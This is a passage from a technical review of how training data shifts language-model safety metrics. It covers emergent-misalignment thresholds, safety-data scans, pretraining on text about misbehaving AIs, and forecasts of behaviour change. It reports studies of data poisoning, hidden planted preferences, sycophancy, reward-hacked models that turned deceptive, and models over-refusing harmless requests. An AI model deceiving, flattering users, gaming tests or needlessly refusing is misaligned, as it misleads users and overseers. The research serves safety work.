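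When Chang and colleagues changed the safety data, the effect also differed between base models. The change lowered the average non-refusal rate from 49% to 25% on one data recipe, from 52% to 36% on a second and from 52% to 38% on a third. The difference between a 24-point fall and a 14-point fall is too large to be post-training noise. Each average covers three base models, so these figures don't show how much the effect varies between runs of one recipe.

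Part of the 24-point fall may also come from the judge, which mistakes many refusals for compliance. Human labels confirmed about 59% of the non-refusals it reported for the original models on the first recipe, but about 76% for those with the new safety data. Multiplying the judge's non-refusal rates by these percentages gives a fall of only 10 points, from 29% to 19%. Both percentages are rough, but the example shows how a judge can distort a sensitivity when its errors change with the setting. Neither extra runs nor branching would remove this error.

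If the effect of a setting varies between base models with standard deviation τ, branching from B base models, with m post-training runs per setting on each, gives the average effect with variance

τ²/B + 2σₚ²/(Bm)

where σₚ is the standard deviation due to the post-training seed, here 2.1 points. Suppose τ is 2 points and the developer can afford nine post-training runs per setting. Using one base model for all of them gives a standard error of 2.2 points. Three runs on each of three base models give 1.5, and one run on each of nine gives 1.2. A developer who will release only the base model in hand can ignore τ and put all nine runs there. One who plans to pretrain again before release should spread the runs over as many existing base models as possible.

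## Thresholds in the share of harmful or safety data

A slope measured from two training runs is useful only if the safety metric changes fairly evenly between the two settings. Several experiments suggest that the metric sometimes stays near zero as the share of bad training data rises, then climbs steeply. A few widely spaced runs aren't enough to measure how steep the climb is.

Most of these experiments concern emergent misalignment, in which training a model on bad examples of a narrow task makes it misbehave broadly. Betley and colleagues reported it in 2025 after fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user. The model then praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Large datasets usually contain some bad examples, so developers want to know how many are enough to cause this.

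### Where misalignment begins

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of good and bad answers, of 6,000 examples each. One set combined secure and insecure code, and another combined correct and subtly incorrect health advice. Each fine-tuned model answered 44 questions, and GPT-4o graded the answers. Misalignment appeared at 25% bad data for health advice but not until 75% for code, where it was mild. The paper used three seeds for each unmixed dataset, but its description of the mixtures doesn't give the number of runs.

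Part of the gap between 25% and 75% may come from the grading. Models trained on code tend to answer other questions with code too, and the grader doesn't count that as misaligned.

In *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, Ouyang, T and Jin (2025) ran a larger scan on GPT-4o, covering code, finance, health and law with 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% correct data and three seeds for each combination. They write in a caption that alignment suffers noticeably only above 75% incorrect data, and not at all for code, but in the discussion they write that misaligned and dangerous outputs rose tenfold at 10–25%. Both could be true if the rate started very low, since a rise from 0.1% to 1% would hardly show on a chart.

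The point for 0% incorrect data in their scan is the original GPT-4o, with no fine-tuning. The step from 0% to 10% therefore introduces both fine-tuning and incorrect data. Fraser and colleagues found that even fine-tuning on harmless data makes models less safe, so some of any early rise may come from the fine-tuning itself.

The apparent threshold also depends on the test. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful chat in shares from 0% to 100%. They usually trained three seeds per share, but six at 20%, 50% and 90%. They asked each model eight questions, first on their own and then with an instruction to format the answer as a Python string.

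| Model and test | Misaligned answers at 20% insecure code | At 90% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o, standard questions | Below 0.4% | Below 0.4% |
| GPT-4o, Python format | 22.3% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1, standard questions | Below 2.1% | Below 2.1% |
| GPT-4.1, Python format | 31.2% | 43.3% |

On the standard questions, the threshold seems to lie above 90% insecure code. With the Python format, most of the rise happens by 20%. If GPT-4o's rate starts near zero, it climbs by about 1.1 points per percentage point of insecure code up to 20%, and by only 0.04 points between 20% and 90%.

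Average misalignment over the eight questions rises steadily, but on some questions it peaks at an intermediate share and then declines, and on some others it appears abruptly. With six seeds at the key shares, a single odd run is unlikely to have produced these patterns.

The same share of bad examples can produce different outcomes on the same test. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) reports that training on one selection of 5% of the bad examples gave a misalignment rate of 20%, while another selection of the same size gave up to 60%. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), the length of the training responses explained much of one apparent change in behaviour. If bad examples are shorter than good ones, changing their share also changes the average response length.

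The curve can be more gradual when the training examples resemble the test. *Safety-Aligned Weights Are Not Enough* (2025) describes fine-tuning Llama 3 on school maths problems mixed with harmful examples. The model's harmful score was 2.2 with no harmful data, 16.2 with 10%, 57.3 with 30% and 71.3 with 50%, with a spread of 0.6 or less at each share. The score rose fastest between 10% and 30%, by an average of about 2 points for each percentage point of harmful data.

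### Scans of safety data

Developers also need to know how much safety data to add, and how much general data to mix with it so the model doesn't start refusing harmless requests. Menezes, Cardoso and Porto (2026), in *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2*, studied this with a 1.7-billion-parameter Brazilian-Portuguese model. They kept 1,539 refusal examples and 280 helpful ones fixed and raised the share of general data from 10% to 60%, training once at each of six shares.

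| General data | Harmful requests refused (of 16) | Harmless requests refused (of 34) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 16 | 11 |
| 30% | 16 | 5 |
| 40% | 15 | 3 |
| 50% | 14 | 2 |
| 60% | 15 | 4 |

Menezes and colleagues identify a "knee point" at a share of 40–50%, where the model is both safe and helpful. The fall from 11 wrongly refused requests to 2 is probably real, but everything else in the table depends on one or two responses. Even 16 refusals out of 16 are compatible with a true refusal rate of about 81%. A 40% share does best on their combined score, but one more unsafe answer would have put it behind both 30% and 50%. They acknowledge they can't separate the rise at 60% from noise, and they recommend 150 to 300 test items per category.

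More repeats and larger tests still wouldn't isolate the effect of the share of safety data. The safety examples stayed fixed, so changing their share meant growing the training set from about 2,000 examples to about 4,500, and the last model also trained for more than twice as many steps. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) describes a scan that also kept the safety examples fixed, at 4,000, and added between 4,000 and 20,000 general ones. More general data preserved more of the model's abilities but reduced the gain in safety.

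A denser scan with a larger test gave a smooth curve. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features*, trained a model on seven amounts of safety data and tested each version on 2,000 harmful prompts. The unsafe rate fell from 2.75% with 600 examples to 1.00% with 1,000 and 0.70% with 1,600, then stopped falling. Because the scan starts at 600 examples, it could not detect a sharp drop below that.

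Li and colleagues also varied the number of harmless requests that sound harmful, paired with helpful answers. Adding 600 of these to 1,200 safety examples cut refusals of harmless requests from 12.0% to 4.0% but raised the unsafe rate from 0.85% to 1.45%. With 1,400 safety examples, refusals of harmless requests were 2.4% with 800 of these pairs, 4.2% with 1,000, and 2.0% with 1,200. The apparent peak at 1,000 could be noise, since the rise from 2.4% to 4.2% is from 12 to 21 refusals out of 500, a difference of only about 1.6 standard errors.

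More safety data can also make a model less safe. In *DataRx*, the researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 on seven ordinary tasks, with and without one safety example per hundred task examples. The average success rate of attacks was:

| Safety data added | Attack success |
| --- | --- |
| None | 20.2% |
| Random examples from Aegis | 7.5% |
| Random examples from BeaverTails | 59.2% |
| Selected examples from BeaverTails | 13.7% |

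The first percentage point of safety data therefore lowers the rate by 13 points or raises it by 39, depending on the source. BeaverTails contains noisy examples, including one whose supposedly safe answer goes along with a request to slip an insect into someone's food. Safety got worse as the share of BeaverTails data rose further. A small amount of Aegis data helped greatly, but adding more sometimes increased attack success again. Safer models also generally refused more harmless requests. A surrogate that takes only the share as input can't represent the differences between these sources.

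### Text about AI in pretraining

Pretraining is so expensive that researchers can test only a few shares of harmful or safety data. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) asked whether training on text about badly behaved AI systems makes a model behave badly. They compared four conditions, training one 6.9-billion-parameter model for each at about 20,000 GPU-hours per run. Each question in their test describes a scenario and offers two actions, one aligned and one misaligned. For some of the questions, the team had generated synthetic documents about similar scenarios.

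| Pretraining data | Misaligned choices, questions with matching documents | Other questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| About 1% added on misbehaving AIs | 51% | 40% |
| About 1% added on well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |

The error bars cover different wordings of the prompt, not different seeds. Run-to-run noise of a few points could explain the rise from 45% to 51%, which disappears on the other questions, but not the fall from 45% to 9%. After post-training, the model trained on text about misbehaving AIs was less misaligned than the ordinary one, so the effect changed sign.

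Testing only two shares, 0% and 1%, can't show whether the effect grows steadily or appears with the first few documents. Another experiment suggests that timing also matters. Tice and colleagues added the documents about well-behaved AIs only in a short final stage, where they made up half of the text. After post-training, this model chose the misaligned action 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% when the documents had been present throughout. The share of documents in this experiment was 50% if one counts only the final stage, but about 0.1% if one counts all the training data.

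### What five shares leave open

Suppose a scan tests 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% bad data, and the true rate of misaligned answers follows an S-shaped curve centred at 35%:

rate = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(s − 0.35)))

Here s is the share as a fraction and k is the steepness. Compare k = 60 with k = 200:

| Share of bad data | Rate, k = 60 | Rate, k = 200 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| 25% | 0.25% | 0.00% |
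| 34% | 35% | 12% |
| 35% | 50% | 50% |
| 36% | 65% | 88% |
| 50% | 99.99% | 100.00% |
| 75% | 100.00% | 100.00% |
| 100% | 100.00% | 100.00% |

At the five tested shares, each curve predicts the other with an R² above 0.99999. The slope at the centre is k/4, which is 0.15 per percentage point for the shallower curve and 0.5 for the steeper one. Cutting bad data from 36% to 34% would therefore lower the rate by 29 percentage points on the shallower curve and 76 on the steeper one. A developer could not tell which drop to expect from any score for output fit on the tested shares.

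The five runs don't locate the threshold either. With k = 200, moving the centre anywhere between 28% and 47% changes the values at the tested shares by at most 0.25 points. But the rate at a share of 30% could be anything from 0% to 98%, depending on the centre.

### Fitting log-odds

One response is to fit the log-odds of the rate, ln(p/(1 − p)), instead of the rate itself. Each curve then becomes a straight line with slope k. At a 25% share, the log-odds are −6 for the gentler curve and −20 for the steeper one, so in principle the existing runs can distinguish them.

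With 800 answers per model, as in the Dubiński experiment, a model would give about two misaligned answers at 25% under the gentler curve and none under the steeper one. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless answer in 400 would add about two false positives, enough to make the steeper curve look like the gentler one.

Zero counts cause another problem, because the log-odds of zero are minus infinity. The usual fix is to add half an answer to each count. If the steeper curve is true, the model gives 0 misaligned answers out of 800 at 25% and 800 out of 800 at 50%. The corrected log-odds are −7.4 and 7.4, which implies k = 59, so the fix makes the steeper curve look like the gentler one. With 8,000 answers, the same fix would give k = 77.

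The method also assumes that the log-odds are linear in the share and that the rate ranges from 0% to 100%, but GPT-4o's rate in the Python format levels off near 25%. The log-odds of the Llama 3 scores with harmful data, treated as percentages, aren't linear either. A line through the log-odds at 0% and 50% harmful data predicts rates of 5% and 27% at the two shares in between, where the measured scores were 16 and 57.

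### Grading answers on a scale

A cut-off can create a threshold in behaviour that changes steadily. Suppose a judge scores the harmfulness of each answer from 0 to 100. The average score rises in a straight line from 10 with no bad data to 70 with only bad data, and individual answers vary around it with a standard deviation of 10. The share of answers that count as misaligned then depends on the cut-off:

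| Share of bad data | Average score | Above 50 | Above 70 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 10 | 0% | 0% |
| 25% | 25 | 0.6% | 0% |
| 50% | 40 | 16% | 0.1% |
| 75% | 55 | 69% | 7% |
| 100% | 70 | 98% | 50% |

Misalignment seems to begin between 25% and 50% with the lower cut-off, and between 50% and 75% with the higher one. The OpenAI grader also uses a cut-off, so the onsets at 25% and 75% could partly depend on where it is set. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026), moving the cut-off from 50 to 90 changed the rates but not the pattern before and after fine-tuning. This supports the claim that fine-tuning increased misalignment, but a before-and-after comparison can't show at what share misalignment began.

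There is some evidence that models change below the OpenAI threshold. Wang and colleagues tracked a "toxic persona" feature, a pattern in GPT-4o's internal activity associated with morally questionable characters. The feature's activity rose substantially with only 5% bad data, while the misalignment score was still zero. The feature was also more active in a model trained to cheat on coding tests. That model also scored zero on the main misalignment test but was more deceptive on other tests.

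Using a graded score assumes that it measures the behaviour of interest. But an average harmfulness of 25 could mean that every answer is slightly careless or that a few are very harmful. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) uses a different graded score, the amount by which fine-tuning raises the log-likelihood of a misaligned answer relative to an aligned one. Models trained on bad medical, financial and sports advice gave misaligned answers 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% of the time. Their average graded scores on ten validation pairs were 0.290, 0.296 and 0.290, which barely reflected the finance model's higher rate. This may be because the fixed answers in those pairs all came from the medical model.

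### Placing runs near the threshold

The most direct remedy is to train more models where the rate seems to jump. A single run at the centre would not test steepness, because both curves give 50% there. Runs at 34% and 36% would easily distinguish the curves, which predict changes of 29 and 76 points between those shares, far more than the usual noise between seeds.

A developer who doesn't know the centre can find it by repeatedly halving the interval. Four runs, each at the midpoint of the interval that still contains the jump, narrow a range of 25% to 50% down to 1.6 percentage points. Matching that precision would take 15 evenly spaced runs. But halving assumes that the rate rises only once and never falls, which isn't true of some of the questions that Dubiński and colleagues asked. It also assumes that every run jumps at the same share.

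*The Viscosity of Logic* (2026) gives a reason to doubt the last assumption. It reports a sweep of β, a preference-training setting that controls how strongly the model is held to its original behaviour. In one 7-billion-parameter model, scores on logic questions jumped sharply at a value of β that depended on the seed. Two other models of about the same size showed no such jump.

Thresholds reported from single runs are therefore hard to interpret. *Subliminal Corruption* (2025) reports a "sharp phase transition" in sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, at around 250 poisoned examples. It appears to plot one model for each number of examples, so another seed might move the jump or make it more gradual.

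Averaging over seeds can mislead in the opposite direction. Suppose every run switches abruptly from 0% to 100% misaligned answers, but the share at which it switches varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. If those shares follow a logistic distribution centred at 35%, the average over many runs follows the gentler curve, with k = 60. A developer who trains one model at 35% would get a rate of either 0% or 100%, even though the average there is 50%. Plotting each seed separately would show the abrupt switches.

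## Predicting a change in behaviour before training

Finding a threshold takes several training runs, and a developer who only wants to know whether a dataset is safe to use would rather not do even one. Some researchers therefore try to predict a dataset's effect from only the data and the original model.

*Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) includes a prompt for getting a language model to read a dataset and list the behaviours that fine-tuning on it would probably change, even on unrelated topics. The list doesn't include the sizes of the changes. Other methods use the original model's internal activity to make numerical predictions that can be checked after training.

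### Adding a dataset's average to the model

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, call the task Data2Behavior. Their method has four steps:

1. Run the original model on each training example. Record the hidden state, the list of numbers with which each layer represents the text, at the last token.
2. Average the hidden states over all n examples, separately for each layer: h = (1/n) Σ hᵢ.
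3. While the original model answers test prompts, add a multiple of this average to its activations a in every layer: ã = a + α·h.
4. Score the answers. The rate of unsafe answers is the forecast for the fine-tuned model.

The forecast relies on the idea that fine-tuning pushes the model's activity towards patterns in the data, so adding those patterns directly should have a similar effect. For Qwen3-14B, a forecast took about 450 seconds on one graphics processor, while fine-tuning took 1,700 to 2,500 seconds.

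In the safety test, Qwen3-14B gave unsafe answers to 40.75% of attack prompts before any fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues then fine-tuned it on four datasets. Two contained 100 harmless instructions each, one with safety-related topics and one without. The other two contained 6,000 code examples each, one of secure code and one of insecure code. The insecure code came from research on emergent misalignment.

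| Training data | True rate | Forecast rate | True change | Forecast change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Instructions with safety topics | 41.85% | 47.25% | +1.10 | +6.50 |
| Instructions without safety topics | 44.85% | 52.10% | +4.10 | +11.35 |
| Secure code | 47.85% | 45.05% | +7.10 | +4.30 |
| Insecure code | 45.40% | 44.85% | +4.65 | +4.10 |

For the instructions without safety topics, the forecast rate is 7.25 points too high, an error of 16%, but the forecast rise is 2.8 times the true rise. For those with safety topics, the forecast rate is 5.40 points too high, an error of 13%, but the forecast rise is almost six times the true rise.

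### Why the change is the stricter test

The error in points is the same whether we score the predicted rate or the predicted change, because the original rate cancels. But a 7-point error that looks small relative to a rate of 45% is larger than a rise of 4 points.

A forecaster can also predict levels well by copying the old ones. Suppose a model shows three behaviours 5%, 40% and 75% of the time, and fine-tuning changes these rates to 8%, 44% and 77%. A forecast of no change has an R² of 0.988 across the three, although it uses no information about the training data. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), which predicts alignment scores after fine-tuning from the earlier model's activations, also correlates the scores before and after, which is a useful check on how much of the later level the earlier one explains.

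A fairer measure is a skill score like the one Zhao and colleagues used for training curves, with "no change" as the zero point. If b is the original rate, yᵢ the true rate after training on dataset i, and ŷᵢ the forecast, then

skill = 1 − Σ(ŷᵢ − yᵢ)² / Σ(yᵢ − b)²

The four safety forecasts have a skill of 0.002. Their average error is 4.00 points, against 4.24 for assuming that fine-tuning does nothing.

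Wang and colleagues compare their method with adding a random vector instead of the data's average. Adding the random vector lowered the unsafe rate to 35.68%, so it predicted a fall for all four datasets, when the rate rose for all of them. Its average error is 9.3 points, which makes it a much weaker baseline than predicting no change. A developer who had already fine-tuned on three of the datasets could also guess that the fourth would raise the rate by the average increase from those three. That guess has an average error of 2.2 points.

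The forecasts do better at comparing similar datasets. Removing the safety topics raised the true rate by 3.00 points and the forecast by 4.85. Most of the error is common to both forecasts, so it cancels when one is subtracted from the other. The method also correctly ranks secure code as worse than insecure code on this test, though it predicts a gap of 0.20 points instead of 2.45. But it ranks both instruction datasets above both code datasets, which is wrong for all four pairs. Its decision accuracy is therefore two out of six pairs.

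Four datasets are too few to establish how well the method works, and the true changes are uncertain. Each rate comes from 200 prompts with ten answers each, so sampling alone gives the difference between two rates a standard error of up to 1.6 points. Wang and colleagues report no repeats with different training seeds. In the models Chang and colleagues studied, changing the post-training seed moved the safety score by about 2.1 points. If the noise is as large here, the rise of 1.10 points could easily be zero, and even a perfect forecast of the average outcome would have an expected skill of only about 0.8.

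*May Research Note* also scores changes, using models trained to follow one constraint and tested on whether they prioritise another. It subtracts the original model's rate a₀ from the new rate a and divides by the room left for a rise:

(a − a₀)/(1 − a₀)

This scoring treats falls oddly, since a drop from 90% to 80% scores −1 and a drop from 10% to 0% scores −0.11, though both are drops of 10 points. But the note has a good way to find out how predictable the changes are, which is to check how well the results of closely related training methods agree.

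### Choosing how hard to push

The forecast depends heavily on α, and nothing in the method says which value corresponds to a given amount of training. Wang and colleagues tried values from 0 to 8. In the main text they say they selected the best result, and in an appendix they say they took the largest value at which the model still wrote coherently. For the two instruction datasets they also report the forecasts at several values:

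| α | With safety topics | Without safety topics |
| --- | --- | --- |
| −2 | 48.00% | 40.35% |
| −1 | 46.00% | 41.00% |
| 0 | 40.75% | 40.75% |
| 1 | 43.25% | 46.90% |
| 2 | 47.25% | 52.10% |
| 3 | 0.50% | 1.10% |
| True rate | 41.85% | 44.85% |

The published forecasts use α = 2, which gives a skill of −3.5 on these two datasets. At α = 1 the skill would be 0.66, so the method may be better than the published forecasts suggest, but choosing α after seeing the true rates isn't forecasting. A developer could instead fit α on datasets with known effects and test it on new ones. At α = 3 the model mostly produces nonsense, which the classifier evidently counts as safe.

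For the data with safety topics, adding the average at a strength of 2 raises the unsafe rate by about 7 points, and so does subtracting it. If the average captured what the model learns from the data, subtracting it should lower the rate. Part of the forecast rise may therefore come from disturbing the model and not from anything in the data.

### Pandas, presidents and the size of the dataset

Wang and colleagues also tested data that gives a model a hidden preference. For example, a model instructed to love pandas continued lists of numbers. The team fine-tuned Qwen3-14B on those lists, then asked it for its favourite animal. The other datasets came from models instructed to favour New York City, Ronald Reagan or the UK, and were filtered to remove visible signs of the preference.

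| Preference | Before | After | Forecast | True change | Forecast change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Panda | 13.4% | 30.0% | 25.8% | +16.6 | +12.4 |
| New York City | 75.8% | 3.4% | 83.0% | −72.4 | +7.2 |
| Reagan | 9.4% | 98.4% | 22.0% | +89.0 | +12.6 |
| UK | 5.4% | 11.2% | 13.0% | +5.8 | +7.6 |

The panda and UK forecasts are good, and much better than forecasting no change. But the true changes range from −72 to +89 points, while the forecasts range only from +7 to +13. The average error over all four forecasts is 40.5 points, against 46.0 for forecasting no change. The method also underestimated the panda preference in a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B, forecasting 23.2% when the true rate was 63.4%.

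The forecast of a rise for New York has the right sign when the baseline is a model fine-tuned on ordinary data without the hidden preference. That fine-tuning also cut the rate, to 0.8%, so the fall came from fine-tuning itself. Compared with that model, the biased data raised the rate by 2.6 points. A developer choosing between two datasets needs this comparison, while one deciding whether to fine-tune at all needs the comparison with the original model.

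A deeper limitation is that the Reagan forecast barely changes with the number of training examples. At α = 1, the method predicts a rate of 15.6% from four examples and 16.6% from 256. Wang and colleagues count this as an advantage, because a forecast needs so little data. But fine-tuning on four examples would surely not have the same effect as fine-tuning on the full 8,747, which raised the rate to 98.4%. The method averages over the examples without accounting for how many there are, and it doesn't use the learning rate or the number of passes through the data. It therefore can't predict how changing any of these settings would affect the outcome unless the developer adjusts α to match.

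The forecast depends on the share of bad data in a mixture only through an average. If a share s of the examples is bad, that average is s·h_bad + (1 − s)·h_good, which is linear in s. Any threshold in the forecast would therefore have to come from how the original model reacts to the push. Wang and colleagues leave mixtures to future work.

### Goodfire's forecast of preference training

In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues at the AI research company Goodfire (2026) directly forecast how preference training would change a model's behaviour. Preference training teaches a model from pairs of a chosen and a rejected response.

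They used a sparse autoencoder, which splits a model's internal activity into thousands of features, each tending to respond to a particular kind of content. They grouped features that are often active together into clusters, such as one for religious texts. They then measured how much more active each cluster was in the chosen responses than in the rejected ones, and predicted that training would strengthen the clusters that were more active in the chosen responses. To test this, they trained Llama-3.1-8B on Dolci, a public dataset of about 260,000 pairs, and compared the model's responses before and after.

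The R² between predicted and actual changes was 0.9. For particular kinds of prompt, many of which each make up only about 0.1% of the data, it was 0.58. Both scores measure predictions of change, so a forecast that just copied the original model's behaviour would get no credit.

However, the R² is taken across clusters within one training run. It shows that the method can tell which features one dataset will shift most, and a developer choosing between datasets needs to know which will shift a given behaviour more. An invented example shows how these can differ:

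| Change in | Dataset A, true | Dataset A, forecast | Dataset B, true | Dataset B, forecast |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bold text | +30 | +29 | +30 | +29 |
| Links | +10 | +11 | +10 | +11 |
| Refusals | −4 | −1 | −1 | −4 |

The R² is about 0.98 for each dataset, but a developer who wanted to preserve refusals would choose the wrong dataset. Bhalla and colleagues also describe their result as a correlation. If their R² is a squared correlation, it would stay at 0.9 even if every forecast were ten times too small.

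Goodfire's announcement, *Predictive Data Debugging*, says the prediction "holds up at R² = 0.9 against what the model actually learns". The figure comes from Goodfire's own researchers, and the company is building the technique into a commercial product.

The method found real problems and correctly predicted the direction in which behaviour would change. It flagged pairs in Dolci that reward compliance with unsafe requests, and the trained model complied with more harmful requests on standard tests. It also flagged flattering answers to nonsensical physics questions, and the trained model flattered users more on such questions, although its general sycophancy scores hardly changed. The size of a change is harder to infer from the data. In another experiment, the team rewrote about 5% of the training examples to mention goblins, and the resulting model mentioned goblins in about half of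 its responses on one set of tests.

### Forecasting changes in values

*Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?* (Sun, Conmy and Engels) forecasts how preference training changes the values a model expresses, such as playfulness or sensitivity to mental health. A longer account, *Where Do LLM Values Come From?*, covers more models and datasets. The test has 43,960 questions, each setting two of 265 values against each other. A language model judges how far each answer favours either value, and a statistical model turns these judgements into a score for every value.

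To make a forecast, the researchers subtract the model's internal activity on each rejected response from its activity on the chosen one and average the differences over the dataset. They then measure how far this average points in the direction that represents each value. They use only the ranking of these measurements, because a value's direction may contain a generic component that almost any dataset would match.

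For the preference training of Olmo 3, the rank correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.741. If the changes were normally distributed, the predictions would order about 77% of pairs of values correctly. But Sun and colleagues found that most of the change came from the model refusing less, and they think their method is probably just detecting this. If one tendency drives most of the changes, the 265 values provide far fewer than 265 independent tests. If refusals drove every change, a forecaster could get a correlation of 1 by guessing the direction of that one change correctly, or −1 by guessing it wrongly.

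Across the other models and datasets, the correlations were mostly positive. Internal activity gave better predictions for preference training, while a text-embedding model, which represents the meaning of text without using the model being trained, gave better predictions for fine-tuning on example answers. The exception was narrow data such as buggy code, which lowered some safety-related values even though the text-embedding model gave no sign of harm. The researchers call the overall results "somewhat inconclusive".

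Two of their experiments show why an average difference can mislead. In a dataset meant to teach harmlessness, the chosen responses were safer than the rejected ones, so the method predicted a safer model. Training instead made the model less safe, because even the chosen responses were much less safe than what the model would have written on its own. The researchers also trained Olmo on a smaller set of preference pairs, then repeated the training with the chosen and rejected labels swapped, which exactly reverses the average difference. A linear forecast would therefore predict equal and opposite changes, but training on the swapped labels increased safety more than training on the original labels reduced it, and the changes from the swapped labels were easier to predict.

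### Why scoring single examples is not enough

A more established approach, training data attribution, starts from a behaviour that has already appeared and scores each training example by how much it contributed. Every behaviour has a highest-scoring example, whatever a model learns from the dataset as a whole. *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* argues that attribution is too limited to explain what a model learns from a dataset. After preference training, Olmo began to validate the beliefs of a user who appeared to be psychotic. The highest-scoring example rewarded compliance, but the lowest-scoring one rewarded refusal, and attribution could not explain why the model learned to comply rather than refuse.

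If 60 examples each push compliance up by one unit and 50 each push it down by one, compliance rises by 10 units. If the numbers are reversed, it falls by 10, yet the highest- and lowest-scoring examples can be the same in both datasets. Adding up all the scores would give the right answer here, and the researchers note that any attribution method can be used to forecast in this way. But addition assumes that examples don't interact, and the label-swapping experiment gives a reason to doubt that effects are so regular.

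Attribution is still useful for correcting unwanted behaviour after training. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* describes a version of OLMo 2 that began to comply with certain harmful requests during preference training. Removing the examples that the method flagged and retraining reduced this behaviour by 63%, while swapping their labels instead reduced it by 78%. Attribution identified which examples to change, but measuring the effect of each change required another training run.

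## Measuring slopes directly: surrogates trained on derivatives and gradients through training

Most of the surrogates described so far, including the GCAM network, were trained only on outputs, so their slopes were a by-product of the fit. Researchers can also measure some of the original model's slopes and train the surrogate on both outputs and slopes. For AI training, they can calculate slopes by differentiating through the training run, which gives one slope for every training example.

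### Training a surrogate on slopes

Sobolev training penalises a surrogate for errors in its slopes as well as in its values. Taminiau, Massart and Grapiglia (2025), in *Enhancing finite-difference-based derivative-free optimization methods with machine learning*, fit a surrogate m to an expensive function f by minimising

L = (1/N) Σ (m(yᵢ) − f(yᵢ))² + (1/M) Σ ‖∇m(zⱼ) − gⱼ‖² + λ‖θ‖²

The first term compares values at N points. The second compares slopes at M points, where gⱼ is the measured slope at zⱼ. The third keeps the surrogate's parameters θ small.

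For the rippled surrogate in the first section, x + 0.01 sin(40πx), the value term is 0.00005 and the slope term is 0.79. The slope term is about 16,000 times as large, so training would quickly remove the ripple. Slope data help less with a weak input. If the true function is x₁ + 0.03x₂ and each input has a variance of 1, leaving out x₂ adds only 0.0009 to each term, so a researcher who cares about x₂ has to give its slope extra weight.

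Westermann, Huber and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of Neural and Polynomial Operator Surrogates*, compared surrogates on two physics problems and found that training on derivatives consistently made better use of a given amount of data. They add that this approach is competitive with other methods only when the derivatives can be obtained with a reasonable amount of computation.

When exact slopes are unavailable, finite differences can approximate them. Taminiau and colleagues use their surrogate to speed up a search for the lowest value of f. The search already estimates a slope at every step by finite differences, so the slope data require no extra computation.

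The surrogate also sees the values used to compute each difference, so the slope might seem to add nothing. Taminiau and colleagues prove that it does. Suppose there is one input and the surrogate passes exactly through the true values at z and z + h. The finite difference g is then [m(z + h) − m(z)]/h, and a Taylor expansion gives

(g − m′(z))² = (h²/4) · m″(ζ)²

for some point ζ between z and z + h. The slope term therefore penalises bending between the two points. The rippled surrogate matches the truth at 0 and at 0.025, so the values there reveal no error. But the finite difference is 1, the surrogate's slope at 0 is 2.26, and the penalty is 1.58. The slope term exposes the ripple without any new runs. It would also flatten a real ripple of the same width, because a difference taken over 0.025 can't detect one.

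### An experiment with and without slope data

Bian and Xie (2026), in *Why and When Neural Networks Improve Local Approximation in Optimization*, tested this kind of search on 117 problems. The problems come from only 13 functions, each run with 4, 8 and 16 inputs and from three starting points, so they are far from independent. After each ordinary step, a neural-network surrogate proposes further steps, and the search keeps a step only if it lowers the true function enough.

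| Method | Problems solved to high accuracy | Surrogate steps accepted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No surrogate | 67 | |
| Surrogate trained on values and slopes | 84 | 70.3% |
| Surrogate trained on values only | 66 | 14.8% |
| Surrogate's slopes used in place of finite differences | 65 | |
| Py-BOBYQA, an existing program that fits quadratics | 103 | |

The search solved 17 more problems with a surrogate trained on slope data than it did alone, but a surrogate trained without slope data didn't help. Replacing the measured slopes with the surrogate's slopes was slightly worse than using no surrogate. The surrogate's slopes were accurate enough to suggest steps that were then checked against the true function, but too inaccurate to use without that check. Py-BOBYQA did better than the search with the surrogate, so the experiment is stronger evidence for slope data than for neural-network surrogates.

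In a separate test where Bian and Xie measured slope errors directly, slope data reduced them only by a factor of 1.16 to 1.66, which seems too little to explain a nearly fivefold rise in accepted steps. The reason may be that the test used points spread evenly over a region, where values alone determine the slopes fairly well. In the search, many points are very close together, initially 0.0002 apart for a problem with four inputs. Their values differ so little that getting the difference wrong barely affects a fit to values, but the slope term divides the difference by the spacing, so the same error matters much more.

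For the largest problems here, with 16 inputs, a finite-difference slope takes 17 evaluations. The search runs these anyway, but a team building a surrogate from scratch would have to run them specially. Holmes and colleagues had already made 4,000 such runs to test their GCAM surrogate, so they could have trained on some of them and tested on the rest.

Noise makes slope data much less useful. Bian and Xie also tried a simulated inventory system with random demand. The noise in each estimated slope was initially about 35, while the true slopes were around 1. Averaging ten runs for each evaluation helped the search itself a lot, but the surrogate still added nothing measurable. Over 30 searches, the surrogate proposed only 31 steps, and the search accepted five of them.

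### Differentiating through a training run

Finite differences are poorly suited to measuring slopes in AI training because they need so many runs, and they are impractical when every training example has its own setting, such as a weight for how much it counts. An adjoint avoids this problem because its computing time hardly depends on the number of inputs, although the one Stephenson used for C-GOLDSTEIN took as long as 18 ordinary runs.

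Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*, apply the same idea to training. Let z be the list of training settings, A(z) the trained model and φ a measurement of that model, such as its loss on test data. The measured output is then a function of the settings,

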